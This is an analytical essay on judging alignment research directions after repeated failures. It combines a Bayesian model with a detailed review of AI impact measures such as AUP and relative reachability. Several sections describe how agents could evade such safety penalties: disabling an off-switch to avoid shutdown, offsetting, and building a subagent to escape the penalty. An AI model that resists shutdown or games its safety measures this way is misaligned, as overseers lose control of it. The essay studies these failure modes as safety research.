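For most alignment directions, nobody has found a workable scheme or proved that none exists, so a critic can only point to failed attempts. Even twenty failures may be weak evidence against a direction, and a short calculation shows when this is the case.

### A simple model

Let p be the probability, before anyone starts, that the direction contains a workable scheme. Let θ be the chance that one independent attempt finds such a scheme if it exists. In an empty direction, every attempt fails. In a direction with a workable scheme, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the direction contains a workable scheme after n failures is

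p(1 − θ)ⁿ / (p(1 − θ)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Suppose researchers make 20 attempts in each of 1,000 directions, half of which contain a workable scheme, and θ is 0.05. All 20 attempts will fail in the 500 directions without a workable scheme and, by chance, in about 179 of the others. Of these 679 directions, 26% contain a workable scheme.

The table gives the result for three values of θ, with p = 0.5. Each failure multiplies the odds of a workable scheme by 1 − θ, and the last column shows how many failures halve those odds.

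| θ | Probability after 20 failures | Failures that halve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | about 3 |
| 0.05 | 26% | about 14 |
| 0.005 | 47% | about 138 |

Let θ be the share of attempts that should succeed if a direction is not empty. If θ is one in five, 20 failures are strong evidence that the direction is empty. If θ is only one in 200, 20 failures are likely either way and hardly change the odds. Two people can therefore accept every counterexample and still disagree about the direction because they assume different values of θ. A critic who counts failures also has to argue for a value of θ.

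Yudkowsky and Christiano have disagreed about how much a failure counts against a direction. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's essay arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without trying to get shut down. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this failure is not much evidence that the task is unworkable. He thinks MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. If MIRI could solve one in ten solvable problems, its failure would lower a 50% probability that the task is workable only to 47%.

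The result also depends on the starting value p. With θ = 0.05, 20 failures lower the probability from 90% to 76%, or from 10% to 4%. Success rates in other sciences are a poor guide to p, because scientists usually choose problems that look just within reach. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people chose to work on alignment because it is important, and that nobody made sure it was solvable.

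In practice nobody knows θ either. Suppose someone considers the three values in the table equally likely and starts with p = 0.5. After 20 failures, the probability that a workable scheme exists is 30%, and if one does, there is a 71% chance that θ is 0.005. The chance of success in another 20 attempts is 8%, down from 29% for the first 20. So the failures reduce the chance of success soon by more than the chance that a workable scheme exists.

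### Variants of one idea, and tests that reject good schemes

Attempts are rarely independent. If 20 schemes are variants of four ideas, and the variants of each idea succeed or fail together, they amount to only four independent attempts. With θ = 0.05, the probability that the direction can work after all 20 fail is then 45% instead of 26%. Many of the 197 entries in the ELK prize contest failed on the same counterexamples, so the contest also amounted to far fewer than 197 independent attempts.

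Many attempts also offer less hope if they are likely to fail together. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, writes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that he does not expect one of the research agendas he likes best to succeed. But if he could say the same of a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas", he would start to think the odds were favorable. If each of a hundred independent agendas has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all depend on the same unlikely assumption, that chance may be little more than 1%.

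The test can also be too strict for practical purposes, as the worst-case standard may be. If the test rejects 80% of the schemes that would work in practice, an attempt with a 20% chance of finding a practical scheme has a 4% chance of passing. Twenty failures then leave a probability of 31% rather than 1%. If the 20 attempts were also variants of four ideas, the probability is 46%.

The correction for a strict test applies when asking whether the direction contains a practical scheme, but not when asking whether it contains one that works in the worst case. Christiano uses the worst-case standard in his research, but he thinks that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in easier cases. On his view, many failures under the worst-case standard are compatible with a good chance that something simpler will work.

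### Which failures come first, and which get published

Researchers often start with ideas that are quick to think of and easy to state. If a workable scheme has to be complicated, these attempts had little chance, so their failure is weak evidence against the direction. Suppose a direction starts with a 50% chance of being workable and, if it is workable, each of the first ten attempts had a 1% chance of success and each of the next ten had 5%. After twenty failures, the probability that the direction is workable is 35%, compared with 26% if every attempt had a 5% chance. If researchers instead began with their most promising ideas, the early failures count more against the direction than the later ones.

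Publication also distorts the record, because a critic who fails to break a scheme usually has nothing to publish. Suppose critics examine 30 schemes, break 20 and write nothing about the other ten. Readers see 20 broken schemes out of 20 and may assume the next scheme will fail too, although the critics broke only two-thirds of the schemes they examined. Builders also discard many bad ideas before anyone else sees them, so the true number of failures may be larger than the published one. A contest reduces both problems because the organizers know how many entries they received and have to judge them all.

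Opinions about whole directions go unpublished too. One commenter on Christiano's reply had privately written a similar list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and mentioned it only after Christiano published his. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private and urged people who disagreed with him to speak up. Another commenter wished that researchers who share Yudkowsky's pessimism about particular directions would be more open about it.

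### One obstacle behind many failures

The model treats each failure as a separate trial, but Yudkowsky and Soares think many proposals fail because of the same few obstacles.

According to *AGI Ruin*, developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behavior must then carry over to conditions where a mistake could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks this point alone defeats many naive proposals. He also argues that training an AI to score well on a goal does not make it pursue that goal in new conditions. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. He thinks this second argument is enough to reject whole categories of proposals.

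Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI rapidly becomes capable in many areas it was not trained on and its alignment does not keep up. He raises this against one plan after another, in dialogues with imagined versions of the plans' supporters. If developers train an AI to be truthful, he asks what will keep it truthful after the turn. If they attach an ELK reporter, the AI may invent concepts that the reporter cannot read, and a reporter that kept up would also have to stay honest through a sharp left turn. If they divide the work among narrow AI services, he expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain the whole alignment problem.

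If Soares is right, the next plan that ignores the sharp left turn will almost certainly fail too, even if the model assigns it a fair chance of success. But plans that ignored the obstacle don't test whether anyone can overcome it. Suppose 18 of 20 failed plans ignored it and two tried to overcome it. Then n = 2 for plans that try to overcome it, and with p = 0.5 and θ = 0.05, the probability that a workable one exists is 47%.

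Soares draws a similar conclusion. He considers the problem "normally hard" but fears "death by problem not assailed" because very few people work on it. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he flatly denies that his pessimism comes from thinking alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. He makes exceptions, such as John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts. He thinks this work does attack the central problem, although he expects it to fail.

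Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible either. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to ReLU, a simple function, max(x, 0), that works much better in neural networks than the complicated one most researchers used for decades. In terms of the model, he believes that workable schemes exist but that θ is tiny and time is short. With p = 0.5 and θ = 0.005, 20 failures still leave a 47% chance that a workable scheme exists, but only a 5% chance that one of the next 20 attempts would succeed. To answer Yudkowsky, a supporter of a direction has to argue that people can find a workable scheme in time.

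In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both men still limit the claim to AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding. The claim therefore covers a family of schemes, although a very large and loosely defined one.

### Replies to the common-cause view

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky moves too easily from "this technique does not immediately solve the problem" to "research on this technique will not help". He considers a direction promising if *some* version of it works, since future researchers will choose the version. A critic therefore has to address whether any version could work. At a minimum, this means answering the strongest current proposals and considering whether the objections will remain hard to overcome as people learn more. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky has not done this for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

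Christiano also disputes the obstacles themselves. Developers train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so he sees no need for good behavior to carry over through one drastic jump in capability. He prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than evolution, because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the current range of human behavior. Neither comparison establishes what training does to an AI far more capable than its trainers, and he expects such breeding to stop working at some level far beyond current human abilities.

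Another reply is that people can learn from failed proposals. Adam Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, says he would not bet on any current alignment proposal, yet thinks the field is making progress. The title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Their conjecture later became the route to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi also notes that Copernicus's theory at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. He disagrees with every solution proposed for ELK, but values the work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they couldn't.

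In the model, productive mistakes raise θ for later attempts. Suppose θ is 1% for the first attempt and rises by one percentage point after each failure. After 20 failures, the probability that a workable scheme exists is 9%. Without learning, it would be 45%, because 20 attempts at 1% each are a weak test. Learning therefore makes a long run of failures stronger evidence against a direction. But it also raises the next attempt's chance of success, from 0.45% to 2%. Shimi's argument is thus a better reason to make another attempt than to believe that a solution exists.

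Commenters raised two further difficulties. One agreed that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but suspected that many bad ideas did too, and asked how to tell them apart early. The same commenter noted that many failed ideas in the history of science turned out to be useful for some other problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve this one. Another pointed out that some problems have no solution, such as finding a formula that solves every fifth-degree equation using only ordinary arithmetic and roots. That commenter wanted at least a few people to look for an impossibility proof in alignment, and reported that Shimi was open to such arguments. Shimi later ran Refine, an incubator for more varied approaches to alignment.

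### How to recognize a common cause

Repeated failures are stronger evidence of a shared flaw if the same counterexample defeats new schemes without being changed. The critic should write the counterexample down before seeing those schemes, in enough detail that it could fail to apply to them. Saying that many schemes fail "for the same reason" is weaker evidence, because a vague enough reason can cover many different failures.

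Suppose a fixed counterexample would defeat 95% of new schemes if they share an obstacle, and 30% if they do not. If it defeats five new schemes in a row, the odds of a shared obstacle rise by a factor of (0.95/0.3)⁵, or about 318. A prior probability of 10% would then rise to 97%. If it defeats only four of the five, the probability rises to 44%. But if a skilled critic can rewrite the counterexample for each scheme, and defeats 95% of schemes that way whether or not they share an obstacle, five successes leave the probability at 10%.

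The new schemes must also differ from one another, because versions of the same idea will fail together. The most informative schemes are those whose builders knew about the counterexample and tried to answer it. In ELK, builders found answers to the first version of the human simulator, and the breaker had to improve it. This is some evidence of a shared obstacle, but it is weaker than if the original counterexample had kept working unchanged.

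Soares's objection only partly passes this test. He asks roughly the same question about each plan but predicts different failures, expecting the truthful AI to change its aims and the ELK reporter to lose its ability to read the AI. The plans had not been tried, so these failures are his predictions, and they all depend on his belief that the sharp left turn will happen. If he is wrong about that, he may be wrong about many plans at once, so objections from one critic can be as closely related as variants of one scheme.

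### When a failed search is evidence

Philosophers of physics have studied a similar inference. Experiments cannot yet test string theory, but many of its experts trust it, partly because nobody has found a good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for alternatives can make a theory H more likely to be right, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. Their proof uses two unknowns, the number of alternatives that exist and the difficulty of finding one. Difficulty covers everything else that affects the search, including the scientists' cleverness and resources. They make five assumptions:

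1. If someone already knows how many alternatives exist, learning that the search failed does not change the probability of H.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more likely to be right.
5. For at least two numbers that might be the true one, the smaller makes H more likely to be right and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search more likely.

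The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are. Frederik Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without the second assumption.

The theorem shows that the probability of H rises, but not by how much. Suppose H either has no alternatives and is certainly right, or has four and a 20% chance of being right. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if there are four alternatives, scientists miss all of them 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. The table shows how a failed search changes the beliefs of two people who start with different views.

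| Initial belief that H has no alternatives | Belief that H is right | Belief that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | from 60% to 73% | from 50% to 63% |
| 10% | from 28% to 35% | from 50% to 83% |

A person who expected alternatives to exist mostly learns from a failed search that they are hard to find. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure may do more to confirm that the problem is too hard for current science than to confirm H.

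In a research direction, people search for a workable scheme, so an empty direction corresponds to a theory without alternatives, and a small θ corresponds to a hard problem. Repeated failure makes both more likely, and we cannot tell from the failures alone which explains them better. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s 2015 no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof in the physics argument cannot convince anyone who doubts that evidence from outside a theory's own subject can support the theory. This objection matters less here, because failed attempts to find a scheme are direct evidence about how easily people find one.

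Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, uses the field's record to separate the two explanations. If theories that scientists trusted for lack of alternatives usually passed their tests later, the lack of alternatives was probably real, since incompetent searchers would not have such a record. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted for decades because they could find no alternative, before they discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. They trusted the general mechanism without trusting any particular version of it, so their argument was about a family of theories rather than a single scheme.

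Even in physics, a failed search needs support of this kind. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) says the argument's obvious weakness is that there may be alternatives nobody has thought of. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid argues that the starting probabilities it requires are plausible in a successful research field. Alignment has no comparable record of researchers declaring a direction empty after a failed search and later being proved right. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of those available. A cautious critic can likewise say that no known scheme in a direction works.

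*AGI Ruin* argues from a failed search. Yudkowsky thinks someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Nobody has found a way to do this with an AI too weak to be dangerous itself, he says, because no such way exists. The failed search alone would be weak evidence, since it was informal and the searchers had no record of success at similar tasks. But Yudkowsky also argues, independently of the search, that stopping everyone else takes great power, so weakness can't be what makes the AI safe. Christiano rejects the premise that one decisive act is necessary. He expects aligned AI to reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, so he thinks people were searching for something they don't need.

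## Judging a long run of counterexamples, with impact measures as the example

An *impact measure* is a penalty meant to keep an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers proposed several, found counterexamples to all of them and repaired many. Nobody has proved that the direction cannot succeed, although this record makes it look as if counterexamples clearly defeated it. Two of the leading researchers, Alex Turner and Victoria Krakovna, have since moved to other work, but the reasons they give have little to do with particular counterexamples.

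### Three ways to measure impact

An AI that is told to make paperclips could, if it were powerful enough, seize the Earth's resources to make more of them. Developers could try to list everything it must not do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a general penalty instead. With it, they hoped, a powerful AI with a crude goal would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone, although nobody had taught it human values. The AI maximizes

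U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success at the task can never make up for an enormous impact.

R compares the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it never started. In the version called "twenty billion questions", developers choose a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination V of answers, the AI estimates how probable V is if it is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference:

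R = the maximum over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

If one combination rises from 2% to 5% and no other changes by more, R is 0.03. The hope is that an AI cannot gain much power without affecting some of the facts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that every such penalty involves. One is the *baseline*, the state of the world with which to compare the present one. The other is the *deviation measure*, which says how far apart the two are. Their own deviation measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the agent has destroyed. The reachability of state x from state s is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The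 penalty for being in state s when the baseline is b is the average loss over all states x:

d(s, b) = the average over x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Suppose a world has 100 states, and an action lowers the reachability of 40 of them from 0.9 to 0. The penalty is 40 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.36. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

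Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post. He argued that an event matters to people because it changes what they are able to achieve, and not because it moves a lot of matter. AUP therefore gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue, and penalizes it for changing its own ability to achieve them. In the form that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested, the reward for action a in state s is

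R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could score on extra goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra goals, and an agent that does nothing could score 10 on one and 6 on the other. If it wedges a crate into a corner, it could score only 4 and 5. The changes add up to 7, which is 44% of the 16 it could score by doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the penalty is 0.29, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

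Five randomly generated extra goals were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a small test world, although none was chosen to be about crates. Turner and his co-authors infer that the abilities to achieve very different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves some of them will probably preserve the one its designers care about.

### How one repair led to the next counterexample

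According to *low impact*, an early reference article on the subject, other researchers "mostly shot down" Armstrong's first suggestions, though this was progress compared with "staring blankly at the problem". The later counterexamples are easier to follow because researchers built them into gridworlds, small grids of squares where an agent learns by trial and error.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent is penalized for deviating from a baseline in which it never acted. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is, say, 2 points per step, an agent that rescues the vase at step 3 and then stands still loses 34 points over the remaining 17 steps and ends with 16. An agent that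 collects the reward and soon puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*, may be penalized for only three steps and end with 44.

In a second gridworld, the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent removes the dish, because the starting state can't be restored once the person eats the sushi. This behavior is called *interference*. In a third gridworld, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.

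The table gives results for relative reachability with discounting (γ = 0.99). A score of 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the undesired behavior.

| Gridworld | No penalty | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: agent never acted | Baseline: agent skipped its last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

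In the sushi and vase worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. Both failures come from the baseline, so they occur with every deviation measure that counts the rescued vase or the eaten sushi as a change. The *stepwise* baseline in the last column avoids both because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later.

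This repair creates its own problem. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline and isn't penalized. The penalty can be far too small when the delayed effect is a shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, people will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch on its next move, so its ability to stay on has a value of 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1 point, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250.

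The fix for delayed effects is a *rollout*, in which the agent simulates several steps of inaction after each option and compares the results. This requires a model of how the world works. Turner and his co-authors gave their planning agents a perfect model, and the version without a model failed the off-switch test. Even with a perfect model, inaction may be a poor standard. A self-driving car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing, so, compared with inaction, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. Avoiding all offsetting also has a drawback. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries ought to close it again.

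Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, so an agent may disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on gives it more options than being shut down. AUP also penalizes gains, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want.

With all these repairs in place, AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, which covered irreversible damage to objects, bumping into a person, shutdown, offsetting and interference. The researchers also undid the repairs one at a time. AUP failed the shutdown test when it no longer penalized gains, and the offsetting test when it used the never-acted baseline. A single scheme thus handled every counterexample on the list, which is much better than having a separate answer to each. But the list was short, and Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that patching stops "when we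 can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may happen long before the scheme is safe.

### Atoms, orbits and weather

Gridworlds leave out most of physics. In the real world, every action rearranges atoms, and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge, because a measure that counted all these differences would rate every action as having an enormous impact.

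Looking only at large objects does not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. A useful measure must therefore weight some changes more than others, and people's interests are the obvious source of the weights.

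AUP avoids comparing physical states, but the same difficulty arises in choosing the extra goals. Krakovna expected that, in the real world, most randomly generated goals would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent could preserve its ability to arrange air and still ruin everything people value. Limiting what the agent can perceive would remove some irrelevant detail but might also hide something important, such as poisonous gas in a room. The remaining repair is to choose or learn goals that resemble human ones, but the measure would then depend on human values.

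*Butterfly effects* are large, unforeseeable consequences of small causes. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter's mood changes, and a very close election goes to Alice instead of Bob. They propose counting only the effects that the AI can predict. Krakovna objected that an AI may then cause unpredictable effects on purpose, since they aren't counted. The easiest remedy she could see was to limit the AI's ability to model its own effects, which would also make it less useful.

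### A robot that builds another robot

Armstrong found a different kind of counterexample to AUP, which he set out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty uses one extra goal, getting a robot onto a red button. The parts of a second robot lie nearby. Under the stepwise baseline, the first robot can escape the penalty completely:

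1. It assembles the second robot without legs. It can still walk to the red button as fast as before, so its ability has not changed and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever serves the blue-button goal. Because of the two idle turns, attaching the legs and switching the robot on doesn't change the first robot's ability either.
3. From then on, the first robot does nothing. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

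The escape depends on the penalty measuring what *this* agent could achieve. The second robot does not have to be clever, and something other than a robot could take its place. In Armstrong's general version, an agent can avoid the penalty by restricting its own future actions. Suppose an agent would be penalized for walking close to the red button, because it could then easily press it. The agent can first lock its own steering so that it cannot turn toward the button.

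If the baseline is instead the world in which the first robot never acted, the second robot still must not disturb what the first could achieve, but the restriction is weaker. The first robot has to avoid *becoming able* to press the red button, whereas the second only has to avoid pressing it. AUP's supporters did not intend to allow a powerful AI that only refrains from using its power in the few ways somebody thought to list.

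Turner had proved that an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal, which might seem to exclude such tricks. However, the theorem ranges over all computable goals and sets no minimum size for the change. Armstrong's example uses a single extra goal. With many goals, the builder of the second robot faces many more constraints, but Armstrong notes that it does not have to reduce the penalty to zero, only do better than it would without a helper.

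Twenty billion questions survives because its questions are about the state of the world, so it makes no difference which robot changes it, though the physical counterexamples still apply. Penalties for *losing* ability also survive under the never-acted baseline. If the first robot gives its own legs to the second, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. But combining this penalty with this baseline brings back the agent that disables its off-switch, and also brings back offsetting unless the penalty ignores reversible changes.

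The obvious fix is to count the second robot's abilities as the first one's. This requires a definition of "subagent", and Armstrong doubts anyone can supply one. In his example, the first robot sets a boulder rolling past the red button. There is no sensible answer to what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still treated the loophole as open and added that an AI could persuade a person to do the work instead.

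### An argument against every impact measure

In the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a claim about all possible impact measures, including ones nobody had written down. He thought that no measure could have all three of the following properties:

- *Objectivity*: it does not depend on human values.
- *Safety*: it prevents every catastrophic plan.
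- *Usefulness*: it lets the AI do things people want.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to get. If every action except inaction carries a penalty larger than any possible reward, the measure is objective and safe, but the AI never does anything. A penalty of zero is objective and useful, but not safe. A penalty based on a perfect account of human values would be safe and useful, but anyone who had such an account would not need an impact measure.

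Turner replied that Shah's pessimism was premature. He wrote that statements about all possible schemes are strong, and that people easily confuse "it really can't be done" with "I don't presently see how to do it". He had worked on AUP for two months and doubted that he had spent five minutes thinking about how to make it less restrictive. He also thought that earlier predictions of impossibility had held back work on impact measures, and that AUP had just overcome several problems of this kind.

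Shah had said from the start that he had no proof. After Turner's reply, he restated the claim as a demand that anyone who proposes an impact measure explain why the argument does not apply to it. The demand is reasonable, but it places a burden of proof on the proposer and does not show that success is impossible. The argument is aimed at a fairly clear family, every measure that ignores human values, but nobody has proved that measures with this property must fail.

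For ambitious tasks, there is a rough argument that safety trades off against usefulness. Suppose one plan cures a disease in a million people and another gives a million people a disease. There is little reason to expect a measure that ignores human values to rate the first as a much smaller change than the second, so a limit strict enough to stop the second will probably stop the first too. But that limit need not stop an AI from making ten paperclips. The argument is therefore much more convincing if "useful" means curing diseases than if it means improving a factory a little. Turner accepted part of this, writing that AUP would probably not permit an AI to secure the future against other dangerous AIs, because doing so takes power and the penalty obstructs good uses of power as much as bad ones.

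Even for ambitious tasks, a special arrangement may get around the limit. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that needs two coordinates to hit it. Two AIs each compute one coordinate, and each considers only the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI judges its own output to have a low impact. But both are on, so the laser hits. This arrangement works only if neither AI can observe the other and people can divide the task in this way, but it shows why a claim about all possible arrangements needs a proof.

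Krakovna responded differently. She agreed that a measure that is both useful and completely independent of values may be impossible, but she thought it mattered only whether an impact measure is easier to design than a full account of what people want. She pointed to a method, which Shah had helped to develop, that infers preferences from the state in which the AI finds the world. For example, if a room is full of unbroken vases, someone has probably taken care not to break them.

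This falls outside Shah's claim as he stated it, which covers only objective measures. But the builder now has to ask whether learning about impact is easier than learning values. Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think it is. The measure can err on the high side, because overestimating impact makes an AI less useful but not more dangerous. People also disagree less about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. If two people do disagree, the AI can use the higher estimate.

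These reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that a learned measure would stay reliable when a capable AI is looking for errors in it. The method Krakovna cited also uses the starting state as its baseline, and according to her own paper, this will cause interference wherever the world changes by itself. Turner also objected. He had wanted an impact measure as a safeguard in case attempts to learn human values fail, and a measure that relies on such learning may fail along with it.

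### "Cannot work" and "would not help"

In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner, who worked on impact measures, but said he thought such work was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment. He added that several other researchers agreed. Turner responded with a public question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. He distinguished two grounds for pessimism, that researchers might be unable to build a good impact measure and that a good one might not be of much use.

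Daniel Filan gave the first kind of answer. Any computer that does something important will alter the weather, the times at which people meet and which children are born. He could not see how an impact measure could exclude these effects unless it used a representation of the world close to the one people use when they judge what is valuable. Getting such a representation might take as much human input as learning values, in which case the impact measure would be unnecessary. He called this more an impression than a belief, because he could not rule out that a good method existed and knew that competent people disagreed.

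Wei Dai gave an answer of each kind. He suspected that impact measures would work in toy models but not in reality, where what counts as a bad side effect is too complicated to capture. He also thought that AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophes. If that was all it did, an AI restrained by it might still do a good deal of lesser harm, so people could not safely use the AI for ordinary purposes, such as inventing a better widget. They would have to save it for tasks important enough to justify the damage.

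The commenter Vaniver doubted that solving the problem of impact measures would help with alignment. Splitting a problem into parts is a good way to simplify it if people can solve the parts separately. Vaniver expected a finished solution to alignment to include something like an impact measure, but did not think that working on the measure by itself would bring anyone closer to that solution. Vaniver still saw a reason to do the research, because relative reachability had made it clearer how much human judgment goes into describing the world.

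Krakovna listed the irrelevant physical factors and butterfly effects described above as serious but possibly solvable problems. She suggested testing impact measures in environments larger than gridworlds, such as Atari games, to find out whether these problems were fatal.

More counterexamples would have strengthened Filan's case, but they would barely affect Vaniver's objection, which would apply even to a flawless scheme. Readers who hear that "people gave up on impact measures" therefore need to know which of the two kinds of pessimism prevailed.

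### Beyond gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that relative reachability in its exact form is impractical for anything larger than a gridworld, because it compares every state with every other. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, provided a suitable test for larger worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells come alive, die or stay as they are depending on how many living neighbors they have. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably, and a level has billions of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to such a world.

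In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in a game where the agent moves through a level and earns points for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The level also contains fragile green patterns, which the reward does not depend on. The researchers measured side effects by how much the green cells at the end differed from what they would have been without the agent.

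They trained AUP in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and that number became the only extra goal.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could achieve this goal from any position.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the real task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

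For comparison, they trained an agent on the task reward alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They usually repeated each comparison on four sets of eight levels, with five runs per set.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | higher | 28% |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
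| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. This is good evidence that the method can work in a large, chaotic world. The results are weaker on the second and third tasks, where a much cruder method, which penalizes the agent for every cell that differs from its initial state, prevented more side effects than AUP. But the cruder method did badly in the task with yellow cells, where the world keeps changing by itself. The agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

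The researchers could not explain some of their results. In the earlier gridworlds, more extra goals had led to fewer side effects, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked badly. They suspected that the penalty may also have made the task easier to learn, which would explain the higher rewards. They mostly tested agents on the levels they had trained them on, although a variant with a new level in every episode also looked promising. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), from another group, also moved the study of side effects from gridworlds to SafeLife.

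SafeLife answers the complaint that AUP would take too much computation outside toy worlds, but it provides little evidence about the other counterexamples. The agent cannot build a second robot, and nearly everything on the screen is part of the game, so the extra goal could depend on few irrelevant facts.

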